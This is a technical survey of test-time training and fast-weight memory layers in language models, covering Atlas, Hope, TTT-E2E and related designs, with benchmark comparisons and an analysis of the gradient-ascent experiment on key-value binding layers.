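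### Atlas: fitting a window of tokens

In the two-key example, the delta rule's second write moves the answer for k₁ from 1 to 1.84, because the inner objective covers only the current token. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, therefore sum the error over the last c tokens:

ℓ(W) = Σᵢ γᵢ ‖f(kᵢ; W) − vᵢ‖², for i from t − c + 1 to t

If the first pair is still in the window at the next token, its error of 0.84 enters the gradient and pulls the answer back toward 1. The slow weights set each γᵢ between 0 and 1, so they can exclude irrelevant tokens. With a window of one token, the update reduces to the delta rule. With a window that covers the whole text, the objective becomes the squared error over all the pairs so far, but Atlas takes only one step toward the best fit per token. The layer has to store the keys and values of all tokens in the window.

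Atlas also expands its keys into products of their entries, which raises the memory's capacity, and it uses Muon for the inner updates, as LaCT does. Most of the gain came from the window and the key expansion, which give the inner loop a better problem to solve, while Muon added little. With 760 million weights, Atlas had a perplexity of 19.97 and an average accuracy of 52.8%. Shrinking the window to one token changed these to 21.98 and 49.3%, and removing the key expansion changed them to 22.14 and 50.6%. Replacing Muon with plain gradient descent slightly improved perplexity, to 19.65, and lowered accuracy only to 52.6%.

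On BABILong, Atlas kept its accuracy above 80% at ten million tokens, where Titans' accuracy had dropped. On shorter recall tasks, Atlas averaged 43.7%, slightly above Titans at 42.3% but well below a transformer at 53.6%.

Behrouz and colleagues prefer the name "test time memorization" to "test-time training" for these layers because typically no learning or skill carries over to an unrelated text once the memory is cleared. Their next project aimed to make learning carry over.

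### Memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) sorts the parts of a model by how often they change. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward blocks never change after training, while attention takes in new keys and values at every token. The paper looks for useful designs between these two extremes.

More broadly, the paper describes pre-training as in-context learning with the whole training set as the context, and momentum in an ordinary optimizer as a memory with its own optimization process. The objective for that memory is minus the dot product of the memory and the gradient. As with linear attention, any running sum would fit an objective of this kind, so we learn little about how momentum works from this description, though it did lead to new designs that can be tested.

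One of these is the continuum memory system, a chain of feed-forward blocks that update on different schedules. Each block keeps its weights fixed for a set number of tokens while its gradients add up, then updates them in one step using the total. If three blocks had periods of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, they would update 16 times, 4 times and once over a text of 8,192 tokens. The gradients can come from the model's main task, such as next-token prediction, so these blocks don't need key-value pairs.

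Behrouz and colleagues expect this to reduce forgetting. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions the slower levels also supply the fast block's starting weights, so the lost knowledge could return to the fast block.

### A memory that makes its own targets

In Titans, fixed matrices produce the keys and values, and fixed slow weights determine the step size and forgetting. Hope replaces these with small memory networks that, like the main memory, change as the model reads. Only the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. Earlier text can therefore change how the layer processes and stores later text.

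These extra memories need something to learn, and it isn't obvious what the right output of a key-producing network would be. Hope lets each memory generate its own target by applying it to the current value:

v̂ₜ = f(vₜ; Wₜ₋₁)

The memory then takes a gradient step on ‖f(kₜ; W) − v̂ₜ‖², treating the target as a constant.

This can be unstable. Suppose a memory consists of one number, w, which starts at 1 and multiplies the input. Let the key be 1 and the value 3, and let each update halve the gap between the memory's output for the key and its target. If the target is the value itself, w goes to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, approaching 3. If the target is what the memory returns for the value, it equals 3w and rises as w grows, so w goes to 2, 4 and 8. Hope's full update also shrinks the memory at each step, but in this example the shrinking would have to be strong to stop the growth. *VisionHOPE* (2026),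 which adapts this part of Hope to image recognition, reports a similar problem in practice, a "stability barrier" created by the unconstrained update, and adds a scheme to control the step size.

The idea of a network that rewrites its own update is older. Schmidhuber proposed self-referential networks in 1993, and Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022, the self-referential weight matrix. A single matrix W produces the layer's output and also the key, query and step size for its own update. Leaving out a softmax on the key and query, the update is

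Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + βₜ (Wₜ₋₁ qₜ − Wₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

This is the delta rule with Wₜ₋₁qₜ as the target, so each update replaces the matrix's output for the key with its output for the query. Training sets only the matrix's starting values. Hope divides these jobs among several deeper networks and processes text in chunks. The keys, targets and step sizes in a chunk come from the weights at the start of that chunk, so a self-modification takes effect only in the next one.

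Hope and the self-referential matrix scored 100% on three tasks that require tracking a simple pattern, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A transformer and DeltaNet scored 0% on two of the three. An LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, also scored 100%, so self-modification isn't necessary for these tasks. Hope's practical advantage over the LSTM and the self-referential matrix is that it can be trained in parallel.

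Designers also still choose the form of the loss and the update, as in TTT layers, so "self-modifying" is less open-ended than it sounds. The difference from TTT layers is that the content of the inner objective depends on fast weights as well as fixed projections.

### How Hope compares

The complete Hope model passes the output of the self-modifying memory through a continuum memory system. The table shows results from the Atlas and Hope papers for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and accuracy is the average over eight tests.

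| Model | Perplexity, *ATLAS* | Accuracy, *ATLAS* | Perplexity, *Nested Learning* | Accuracy, *Nested Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 18.53 | 52.3% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| DeltaNet | 17.71 | 52.1% | 18.62 | 51.4% |
| Titans (memory only) | 15.60 | 56.8% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Atlas | 14.97 | 57.6% | – | – |
| Hope | – | – | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Hope has the best scores, but all ten of the individual results for Titans are identical in the two papers, even though the Hope paper describes a different mix of training text and a learning rate tuned for each model. Behrouz and colleagues probably copied these results instead of training Titans again. The transformer's results did change. Its accuracy rose by 1.1 points, almost as much as Hope's 1.2-point lead over Titans, so Titans might also have improved with retraining.

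Atlas isn't among Hope's baselines. The strongest version of Atlas at this size averaged 58.03%, against 58.04% for Hope. With 760 million weights, Atlas averaged 52.8% and Hope 52.3%. So there is little evidence that Hope is better than Atlas at ordinary language tasks.

The evidence that Hope's parts contribute is better, because Behrouz and colleagues removed them one at a time. When they replaced the memory that produces values with an ordinary fixed projection, average perplexity rose from 12.2 to 13.9 and accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1%, the largest drop in accuracy of any change. Removing the continuum memory system had a smaller effect, raising perplexity to 13.0 and lowering accuracy to 57.3%.

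On long texts, Hope did better than Titans but usually much worse than attention. At 16,000 tokens, it found a hidden number 78.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for Titans and 94.2% for a transformer. When the model had to pick the right item from several similar ones in the text, Hope scored 14.8%, Titans 8.2% and the transformer 61.4%. Hope maintained its performance on BABILong up to ten million tokens, but only after fine-tuning, and the paper says that all the small models can do much worse without it.

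### What Hope shows about continual learning

Networks that train on new material often lose what they knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge without this loss. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* calls Hope a proof of concept and says the approach "ultimately helps solve issues like catastrophic forgetting". The paper says more cautiously that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more.

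The main experiments on continual learning also used a different model from the one in the table. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights, kept their attention layers, and turned their feed-forward blocks into a continuum memory system. They then trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. These models did not include the self-modifying memory, so the experiments did not test whether it helps with continual learning.

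In one set of tests, the models had to sort short texts into categories, such as 77 kinds of questions from bank customers, while new categories kept appearing. The modified models were more accurate than ordinary Llama models that had received the same extra training and saw the examples in their context. They also beat two methods designed for continual learning.

Another test had the models learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in the context and then translate phrases into English. When they learned only one language, the modified models did as well as or better than ordinary in-context learning. When they learned both in succession, the ordinary model lost most of what it had gained. The modified model did better with each added memory level, and with three it almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language alone.

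These results show that slower blocks can preserve information a model would otherwise lose between a few tasks, but not that a model could keep learning through months of use. That would require some blocks to keep their changes from one text to the next, which also matters for safety. In the fully nested version, however, each faster block returns to its starting weights when its context ends.

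Di Nepi and colleagues froze the slow weights of their small Titans model and let only the memory keep training on its key-value objective. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer suited the changing memory. Hope's projections also change, which might avoid this mismatch, but its continual-learning tests didn't include changing projections.

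Reproductions of Hope are at an early stage. According to *HOPE*, an unofficial version on Hugging Face, no official code or weights exist. This version implements the self-modifying memory and the blocks with different schedules, and takes about seven hours to train on one graphics processor. It has 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth as many as the larger Hope model, so it can show that the method runs but can't confirm the published scores.

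## Test-time training on next-token prediction itself

The memories in the last two sections mostly learn to return values for keys, which is useful only as far as it helps the network predict text. The fast weights could instead learn next-token prediction itself. Any text provides the labels for this, because each token is the correct answer to a prediction the model could have made from the tokens before it.

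Researchers had long done this with ordinary language models under the name *dynamic evaluation*, in which the model keeps taking gradient steps on its usual loss as it reads. *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models* (Clark, Guu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this improves predictions substantially but takes more than three times as much computation as ordinary inference. Ordinary training also doesn't prepare a model's weights for such updates, so Clark and colleagues added a fast-weight layer that takes gradient steps during training too. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a whole section of the network. Its method is called TTT-E2E, for "end-to-end", because the inner and outer loops both use the next-token loss.

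### Starting weights that learn well

Tandon and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer without attention, which predicts each token from the previous one alone. Let ℓₜ(W) be the model's loss on token t with weights W. After each prediction, a gradient step on this loss updates the weights from Wₜ₋₁ to Wₜ.

Ordinary training chooses W₀ to minimize the average of ℓₜ(W₀), as if the weights would never change. TTT-E2E minimizes the average of ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁), the loss the model incurs while it learns. On texts of 128 tokens, gradient steps helped the model only slightly when W₀ came from ordinary training, but when W₀ was trained by TTT-E2E, the model predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

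An example with one weight, w, shows why the two methods choose different starting points. Suppose that half of all texts are "flat", with a loss of ½w², and half are "steep", with a loss of 2(w − 1)². The best fixed weight is 0.8, close to the optimum of 1 for steep texts. If the model takes one gradient step of size 0.2 on a text before we score it, the step covers 80% of the distance to the optimum on a steep text but only 20% on a flat one. The best starting weight is then 0.2, close to the optimum of 0 for flat texts, where the step helps less. Before the step, the two losses add up to 1.30 for a start at 0.2 and 0.40 for a start at 0.8. After the step, they add up to 0.064 for the start at 0.2 and 0.208 for the start at 0.8.

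To find this starting weight, the outer loop has to know how a change in w₀ would affect the weight after the step. Since w₁ = w₀ − ηℓ′(w₀), the chain rule gives

dℓ(w₁)/dw₀ = ℓ′(w₁) × (1 − ηℓ″(w₀))

The bracket contains ℓ″, the gradient of a gradient. The bracket equals 0.8 for flat texts and 0.2 for steep ones, so the outer loop accounts for the inner step correcting most of the error on steep texts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a first-order method that takes less compute because it leaves out the second derivative. In the example, this would make the bracket 1, and the outer loop would settle at 0.5, where the total loss after the step is 0.10.

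### Windows, chunks and the last quarter of the network

The full design brings back attention, but only over a sliding window of the last 8,000 or so tokens. The model updates its fast weights once per chunk of about 1,000 tokens. Averaging over a chunk reduces the effect of the extreme gradients that single tokens can produce. As in LaCT, the window covers the tokens that the fast weights have not yet learned from.

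The fast weights are feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Updating the attention or normalization layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. In the version with 760 million weights, 88 million are fast weights.

In the key-value binding layers described above, each layer has its own inner objective. TTT-E2E computes one loss at the end of the network and sends its gradient back through the last quarter of the network, so all the fast weights serve a single objective. Tandon and colleagues measured the effect of this change in a model with 760 million weights and a context of 8,000 tokens. Sliding-window attention alone had a loss of 2.827, and adding a key-value binding memory similar to LaCT's lowered it to 2.818. Replacing the binding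 objective with next-token loss lowered it to 2.806, a slightly larger drop than the one from adding the memory. The final design, which updates fewer but larger layers, reached 2.805.

### Loss, speed and recall up to 128,000 tokens

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion weights. They trained the largest ones on 164 billion tokens, first on web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens and then on books in sequences of up to 128,000.

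At 128,000 tokens, sliding-window attention alone had the highest loss, and adding TTT-E2E to it gave the lowest. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind full attention as texts grew longer, while TTT-E2E kept about the same lead over full attention at every length. *Learning Long Context at Inference*, a summary of the work, puts that lead at about 0.015 in loss, or roughly 1.5% lower perplexity. The lead shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights and then nearly leveled off, so it is unclear how much would remain at the scale of leading models.

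TTT-E2E takes about 25 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens of prompt, however long the prompt is. Full attention takes about 12 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens when the prompt is 8,000 tokens long and about 70 when it is 128,000. TTT-E2E is therefore about half as fast at 8,000 tokens but 2.7 times as fast at 128,000. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a 35-fold speedup at two million tokens, but the published loss measurements stop at 128,000.

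The results on exact recall were much worse. The models had to find a passkey hidden in an unrelated text:

| Length of text (tokens) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sliding window alone | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of the text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

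TTT-E2E's scores closely follow the last row, so apparently the model found the passkey only when it was still inside the attention window, and the fast weights contributed nothing. Tandon and colleagues explain that the method compresses a text and drops details that seem irrelevant. An arbitrary number in the middle of a novel does little to help predict the rest, so training on next-token loss does little to preserve it. But the binding objective did no better. The key-value memory found the passkey 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens.

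Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention in average loss comes from early tokens. The lead exists even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when both models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that an ordinary transformer's weights have to work for every position in a long text, whereas TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to work until the first update. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, point out that the lead stays roughly constant over the first 8,000 tokens, although it should grow if TTT-E2E were learning more from the context than full attention does. They also estimate that the 3-billion-weight TTT-E2E model stores about 52% more data per text than the transformer at that length. The updates evidently allow a model with a short window to keep pace with full attention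 on long texts, but much of its lead comes from the starting weights.

### The cost in training

TTT-E2E takes 3.4 times as long to train as full attention on sequences of 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it is 1.2 times as fast, but most pre-training uses short sequences. One reason for the slowdown is that FlashAttention, the standard software for fast attention, doesn't support gradients of gradients. Another is that the outer loop needs the fast weights from every point in the text, and the program has to recompute some of them because storing them all would take too much memory.

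Tandon and colleagues propose writing custom attention code or starting from an ordinary pre-trained transformer, so that only the last part of training needs the slow procedure. *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026) addresses the related problem of slow training in models that update after every token. It trains a helper network to predict all the gradients in advance, so that the main model can process a whole sequence in parallel, and removes the helper after training. The method uses first-order gradients. In a model with 300 million weights, where only the last feed-forward layer adapted, it reached a loss of 2.5707, compared with 2.5726 for updates in four chunks and 2.5733 for no updates. The gain is very small, and Liu and Liu call the work preliminary.

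### Adding fast weights to existing models

*In-Place Test-Time Training* adapts an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It uses the last matrix of existing feed-forward blocks as the fast weights and trains the model further to make use of the updates. Sending the full next-token loss back through the network would take a lot of computation, so each adapted layer uses a local loss instead, the negative dot product between its output and a target vector. This gives the additive update of linear attention, except that the matrix starts from its pre-trained values. The key is the block's internal activation, and the target is a trained mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. If the text contains "Hakuna Matata", a target built from the current token stores "Hakuna" under "Hakuna", while one built from the next token stores "Matata"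 there. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that only the next-token target raises the probability of "Matata" when "Hakuna" appears again. The proof doesn't rule out key-value binding layers learning to do this too, since earlier layers can mix neighboring tokens before they reach the memory.

The researchers tested the method by training Qwen3-4B, an open model, on about 35 billion more tokens. On the long-text tests in RULER, the resulting model reached 78.7% accuracy at 64,000 tokens and 77.0% at 128,000, compared with 74.3% and 74.8% for a model given the same training without fast weights.

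In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) changed the target to the same layer's hidden state at the next position, passed through a trained matrix. This vector combines the next token with everything before it. Their method, TTT-NTP, raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.8% to 59.7% on RULER texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and improved three other models by 2.9 to 4.1 points.

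In the same experiment, In-Place TTT lowered Llama's score to 51.8%. But the further training alone lowered it to 49.9%, so In-Place TTT recovered some of the loss. The models also had only 0.4 billion tokens to adapt, far fewer than in the original work. Better evidence for the new target comes from a test on Qwen3-4B in which Ouyang and colleagues changed only the target. At 16,000 tokens, the model scored 82.4% with the next hidden state as the target and 68.9% to 73.3% with mixtures of several neighboring positions.

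TTT-NTP uses a different inner objective during training than when answering a prompt. It makes additive updates during training, but when answering a prompt it computes a least-squares fit to the targets in one calculation, with a penalty on large changes. When Ouyang and colleagues applied the training objective to a whole prompt at once, Llama's score fell to 12.6% because frequent keys dominated the update. Both loops can loosely be called "next-token prediction", but the inner loop fits hidden vectors and doesn't compute token probabilities.

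### Where the two objectives agree, and where they can differ

In TTT-E2E, the agreement is exact in one respect. For a text of n chunks, the outer loop minimizes

L(W₀) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where ℓᵢ is the average next-token loss on chunk i. The inner loop takes the gradient of the same ℓᵢ at the same Wᵢ₋₁. Unlike in a key-value binding layer, the text itself supplies the targets, so a fall in inner loss always means better prediction of the tokens in that chunk.

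But the model has already made those predictions when the update happens, so the update can only help with later tokens, which the inner step doesn't take into account. The outer loop does account for them, because it follows each update's effects to the end of the training text, but it can only prepare the model for texts like those in training.

The choice of data can matter even when the loss stays the same. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that In-Place TTT raised accuracy on questions about long chat histories only from 33.4% to 33.6%. Larger updates on passages that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while larger updates on irrelevant passages lowered it, to 29.6% in the worst case. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also has the model select relevant passages before training on them.

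The difference is greater when a model learns from its own output. TTT-E2E updates on generated tokens, like any others, once they fill a chunk. Tandon and colleagues had their model continue book excerpts for 8,000 tokens and found the text reasonable. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) extended the test to streams of 128,000 tokens, most of them generated. It compared models that kept the updates from generated text with models that discarded them, measuring how well each predicted passages written by people. Keeping the updates raised the loss by an additional 3.01 in a model with 125 million weights, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion. An increase of 0.40 makes perplexity about 50% higher, and an increase of 3.01 makes it about twenty times as high.

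This damage came from a loop in which the updated weights generated the text for the next update. In the smallest model, the output became almost entirely repetitive. When a frozen copy of the model generated the text instead, over 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models, so generated text alone doesn't explain it. Luo and colleagues also isolated single updates within the loop. On average, an update lowered the loss on the chunk it came from by 0.035 but raised the loss on the next human-written passage by 0.038. On human-written streams, by contrast, keeping the updates lowered the loss by 0.034. Luo and colleagues removed nearly all the damage in the two smaller models by keeping an update only if it didn't worsen predictions on a separate human-written passage.

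The starting weights can also change what the inner loop achieves. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) trains starting weights and step sizes so that ordinary language-modeling updates on documents make a model better at answering questions about them. The inner loop never receives the questions or answers. The outer loop finds weights from which an update toward predicting the document also improves the model's answers. The paper calls such weights a "gradient shaper". Two models with the same inner objective can therefore learn different things from the same document.

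## What happened when researchers reversed the inner objective

A built-in optimizer takes steps that should lower its inner objective, but the rest of the network may work just as well if the objective doesn't fall. Researchers can test this by making the inner loop raise the objective instead and training the network again. Junchen Liu and colleagues at Nvidia did this in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, released in February 2026 and later presented at the ICML conference. The retrained networks performed about as well as the originals.

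### Gradient ascent, missing queries and extra steps

The experiments covered two designs that bind keys to values. One was LaCT, the large-chunk design, which Liu and colleagues used in a language model with 760 million weights and in a smaller model that generates new views of a scene. The other was ViTTT, an image classifier with 90 million weights. ViTTT's fast weights have two separate parts. One is a small gated network,

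f(x) = SiLU(W₀ x) ⊙ (W₁ x)

where SiLU is a smooth function similar to GELU. The other is a convolution that combines each image patch with its eight neighbors. LaCT and both parts of ViTTT use the dot-product objective, −f(k) · v.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues reversed the sign of the inner gradients and trained models from scratch. In a second experiment, they trained models that read the memory with the key instead of the query.

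| Model | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | New views (PSNR in decibels, higher is better) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The paper gives one number per model and doesn't report how much it varies between runs, so the small gains may be due to chance. But neither change did much harm.

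Liu and colleagues then tested models that had already been trained in the normal way. When they took up to 64 inner steps instead of one, the inner loss improved but the results got worse. The language model's perplexity rose by well under one point, while the view generator's score fell by several decibels. They also plotted the view generator's queries and keys and found them in different regions, which means the memory is trained on one kind of input and then queried with another.

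The researchers concluded that these layers don't store and retrieve key-value pairs. NVIDIA's project page, *The Memorization Paradox*, calls the gradient ascent result "impossible under a memorization interpretation".

### The linear-attention theorem

Liu and colleagues propose that the layers are a form of linear attention. Their theorem covers any memory of the form f(x) = W φ(x), where the last layer, W, is linear and has no bias. The earlier layers, φ, can be nonlinear, and the inner loop can update them too.

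As with any linear layer, one gradient step adds an outer product to W:

W_new = W + g φ(k)ᵀ, where g = −η ∂ℓ/∂f(k)

If the layer takes one such step for each token, its output after token t is

yₜ = (W₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φₜ₊₁(qₜ)

φ has subscripts because the earlier layers may change from token to token. The expression has the form of linear attention, with φᵢ(kᵢ) as the key, gᵢ as the value and φₜ₊₁(qₜ) as the query. Momentum only multiplies each gᵢ by a number. The gated part of ViTTT doesn't end in a linear layer, so it needs a separate derivation, which gives linear attention with gates on the values and the output.

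The theorem is correct, but it covers so many layers that it reveals little about any one of them. The delta rule also fits it, with φ leaving its input unchanged and gᵢ equal to the step size times the memory's error. The sum is then the sum of writes that DeltaNet's chunked method computes, and those writes depend on the errors. The theorem allows all three vectors to depend on the fast weights, and so on everything the layer has read, whereas in ordinary linear attention the slow weights compute each key and value without using the layer's memory.

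Getting ordinary linear attention also requires freezing φ, using the dot-product objective and not rescaling the fast weights. Another difficulty is that the paper's formula for LaCT applies the optimizer, Muon, to each outer product separately, while LaCT applies it to their accumulated sum. Muon is not linear, so the two results differ.

### From LaCT to plain linear attention

Liu and colleagues also simplified the models one step at a time, training a new model after each change. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it, and a dash means the change didn't apply.

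| Change | Language (perplexity) | New views (PSNR) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Update only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Stop rescaling the fast weights | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| Use the same step size for every token | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | – | – |
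| Remove Muon (in ViTTT, gradient normalization) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

The last row is plain linear attention with a learned starting matrix. Its perplexity of 16.80 is 0.37 above the original LaCT's, a gap that Liu and colleagues round to 0.4 and call minor. The perplexity is also 0.87 above that of the best variant, which updates only the last layer.

Almost all of the language model's drop in performance comes from the final change, removing Muon. A single matrix with Muon reaches 15.97, nearly as good as the best variant, and removing Muon adds 0.83. So most of LaCT's components were unnecessary in this test, but Muon, which is part of its inner optimizer, did help, and ordinary linear attention has no equivalent.

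The paper's two speedup figures also use different baselines. When the inner loop updates only the last layer and no longer rescales it, the hardware can process many chunks at once, which makes the simplified layer up to 4.0 times as fast as when it processes chunks one after another. The other figure, a 1.19-fold speedup, compares training a whole simplified model with training the original LaCT.

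### A dot product has no preferred sign

The form of the inner objective, −f(k) · v, makes the result with gradient ascent less surprising. Gradient ascent with the value v changes the fast weights in exactly the same way as gradient descent with the value −v. A trained matrix produces the values, so the outer loop can cancel the reversal by learning the same matrix with the opposite sign.

In the two-key example, plain addition gave W = (2.2, 1.6). Ascent with the same values gives (−2.2, −1.6), and ascent with the values −1 and −2 gives (2.2, 1.6) again.

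Some layers can't reverse their values so easily. *Recurrent Point Transformer via Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a LaCT layer that passes its values through SiLU, which never returns anything below about −0.28, so the layer can store a large positive value but not its opposite. However, Hu (2026) proves in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* that training can absorb the sign another way if the memory's last layer is linear and has no bias.

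Suppose we switch a network from gradient ascent to descent, and reverse the signs of the memory's last-layer starting weights and of the matrix that reads the memory's output. At every step, the last layer's weights are then the negatives of those in the original network. The memory's earlier layers change as before, because reversing the last layer also reverses their gradients, which cancels the switch to descent. The read-out matrix restores the sign of the output, so both networks compute the same thing. The proof extends to momentum that starts at zero and to any optimizer whose step reverses when the gradient does, such as Muon.

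It also follows that if the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, and the memory has its own read-out matrix, retraining with ascent is a mirror image of training with descent, and any difference in the results would be due to chance. Real models can deviate from this, for example if the memory shares a projection with other parts of the network, which Hu says needs separate analysis.

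Hu also read the experiment code and found that the ascent option for ViTTT reverses only the gated part, while the convolution still uses gradient descent. The 79.61% accuracy therefore comes from a model that raises one inner objective and lowers another.

Gradient ascent is compatible with a memory. A layer that raises −f(k) · v stores −v under the key, and the read-out can turn it back into v, so Nvidia's word "impossible" is too strong. But the result shows that the stated objective doesn't determine the network's predictions. The inner losses of Hu's two networks are exactly opposite on any text, so one falls whenever the other rises, yet both networks give the same predictions.

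### Squared error does have a preferred sign

The argument doesn't carry over to squared error, as a short derivation shows. With a key of length 1 and a step size b, the delta rule's descent step changes the memory's answer from W k to (1 − b) W k + b v. Ascent reverses the sign of b:

W_new k = (1 + b) W k − b v

Reversing the sign of v corrects the second term but not the first, because ascent still multiplies the old answer by 1 + b, whereas descent shrinks it. Under ascent, the error grows by the same factor with each write. With b = 0.5, writing the same pair ten times reduces the error to about 0.1% of its original size under descent and makes it about 58 times as large under ascent.

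In the two-key example, if we negate the values and use ascent with b = 1, the memory ends up at (2.56, 2.08) and returns 3.2 for k₂ instead of 2. Before the second write, it already returned 0.6 for k₂. Descent subtracts this 0.6 and gets 2, addition ignores it and gets 2.6, and ascent adds it again and gets 3.2.

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that a step on this kind of objective cannot raise it if the normalized step size is between 0 and 2. Gradient ascent amounts to a negative step size, which is outside that range.

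A network might still work with ascent on squared error. Forgetting or rescaling the fast weights could limit their growth. Training could also make the steps very small and the values very large. The layer would then write as much as before, but the term that enlarges the old answer would nearly vanish. That would leave plain linear attention, and the network would work only because it no longer corrected errors.

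Hu tested the reversal in a small experiment. A network read 12 labeled examples from eight classes and had to classify a new one, using a matrix memory with squared error and a fixed step size of 0.35. Over three training runs each, accuracy was 79.5% when the memory used gradient descent and 70.4% when it used ascent. Guessing would give 12.5%, so training made up for most but not all of the effect of the reversal.

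TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP fall somewhere in between. They use squared error, but they normalize the memory's output first. Expanding the square shows why this matters:

‖y − v‖² = ‖y‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 y · v

If normalization gives every output y the same length, only the last term of the squared error can change, so the error behaves like the dot product. Hu proves that the part of the gradient that corrects the memory's own output almost vanishes at the initial settings. During training, the network learns a separate scale for each entry of the output, so some of the correction returns. In three trained models, the correcting part was 25% to 32% as large as the full gradient. Nobody has reported training a large TTT-Linear model with ascent, so we don't know whether it would match the original.

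Liu and colleagues didn't test Titans or Atlas either, because no implementations were available. They expect their findings to extend to both, which meet the theorem's conditions. The rewriting extends to them, but the gradient ascent result may not, because both use squared error. The paper also excludes TTT-E2E. Its targets are the actual next tokens, so slow weights can't reverse their sign.

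### Do queries and a better fit matter?

The other observations are also weaker evidence against the memory interpretation than they seem. LaCT's language model reads its memory before updating it, so a token that reads with its own key still performs a lookup: it gets what earlier chunks stored under similar keys, rather than its own value. The experiment shows that the layer doesn't need a separate query.

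A mismatch between queries and keys doesn't rule out retrieval either. In softmax attention, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key would leave all the scores the same, although the two sets of vectors would look different in a plot. The mismatch is a more serious problem for a nonlinear memory, which may respond unpredictably to inputs unlike those it learned from.

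Extra steps hurt because the slow weights had learned to produce keys and values that work well after exactly one step. Liu and colleagues themselves blame this difference between training and use, which would hurt a real memory too. Similarly, extra steps helped Energy-Based Transformers only if training had varied the step size. In *GradMem* (2026), where the model writes a text into memory by gradient descent on its error in reconstructing that text, extra steps did improve retrieval. The method was about as good as TTT-Linear with one step and had the best overall results with more, using a memory of 1,024 numbers compared with about 49,000 for LaCT.

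Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, tested whether LaCT benefits from accounting for its earlier writes. They trained a normal LaCT language model with 500 million weights and a version that computes every gradient from the starting weights, as if the memory had learned nothing yet. The version that ignored earlier writes found hidden facts more often, 37.9% of the time against 28.3% for normal LaCT. Its whole advantage came from one of the three kinds of test, where it scored 90.9% and normal LaCT 44.9%. Normal LaCT did better on the other two, with 28.1% against 15.8% and 11.8% against 7.0%, so the overall result seems to give Liu and colleagues only limited support.

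Li and colleagues suspected that a network memory is hard to train in a single pass. In a separate test on keys and values from an ordinary transformer, a plain matrix could fit the pairs better than a two-layer network after one pass, but the network could fit them better after 16. They therefore gave each layer of a two-layer memory its own squared-error target and updated it with the delta rule. In the LaCT design, this raised the average retrieval score to 50.5% and lowered the training loss. The better inner learning procedure improved results here, so the quality of the inner fit can matter.

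Evidence also suggests that nonlinear memories can do things that plain linear attention can't easily do. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the softmax attention layers of a trained image classifier that had 72.1% accuracy. When they trained only the new weights, linear attention with extra trained projections reached 24.4%, and a two-layer memory reached 66.0%. When they trained all the weights, the scores were 66.2% and 68.1%. Most of the difference disappeared once the rest of the network could adapt, much as retraining removes the effect of a reversed sign.

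### What a trained network relies on

Hu also changed the inner loop of trained TTT-Linear models without retraining them and measured how well they then predicted about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Inner loop | Perplexity, 760 million weights | Perplexity, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the correction for the memory's own output | 13.15 | 11.68 |
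| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
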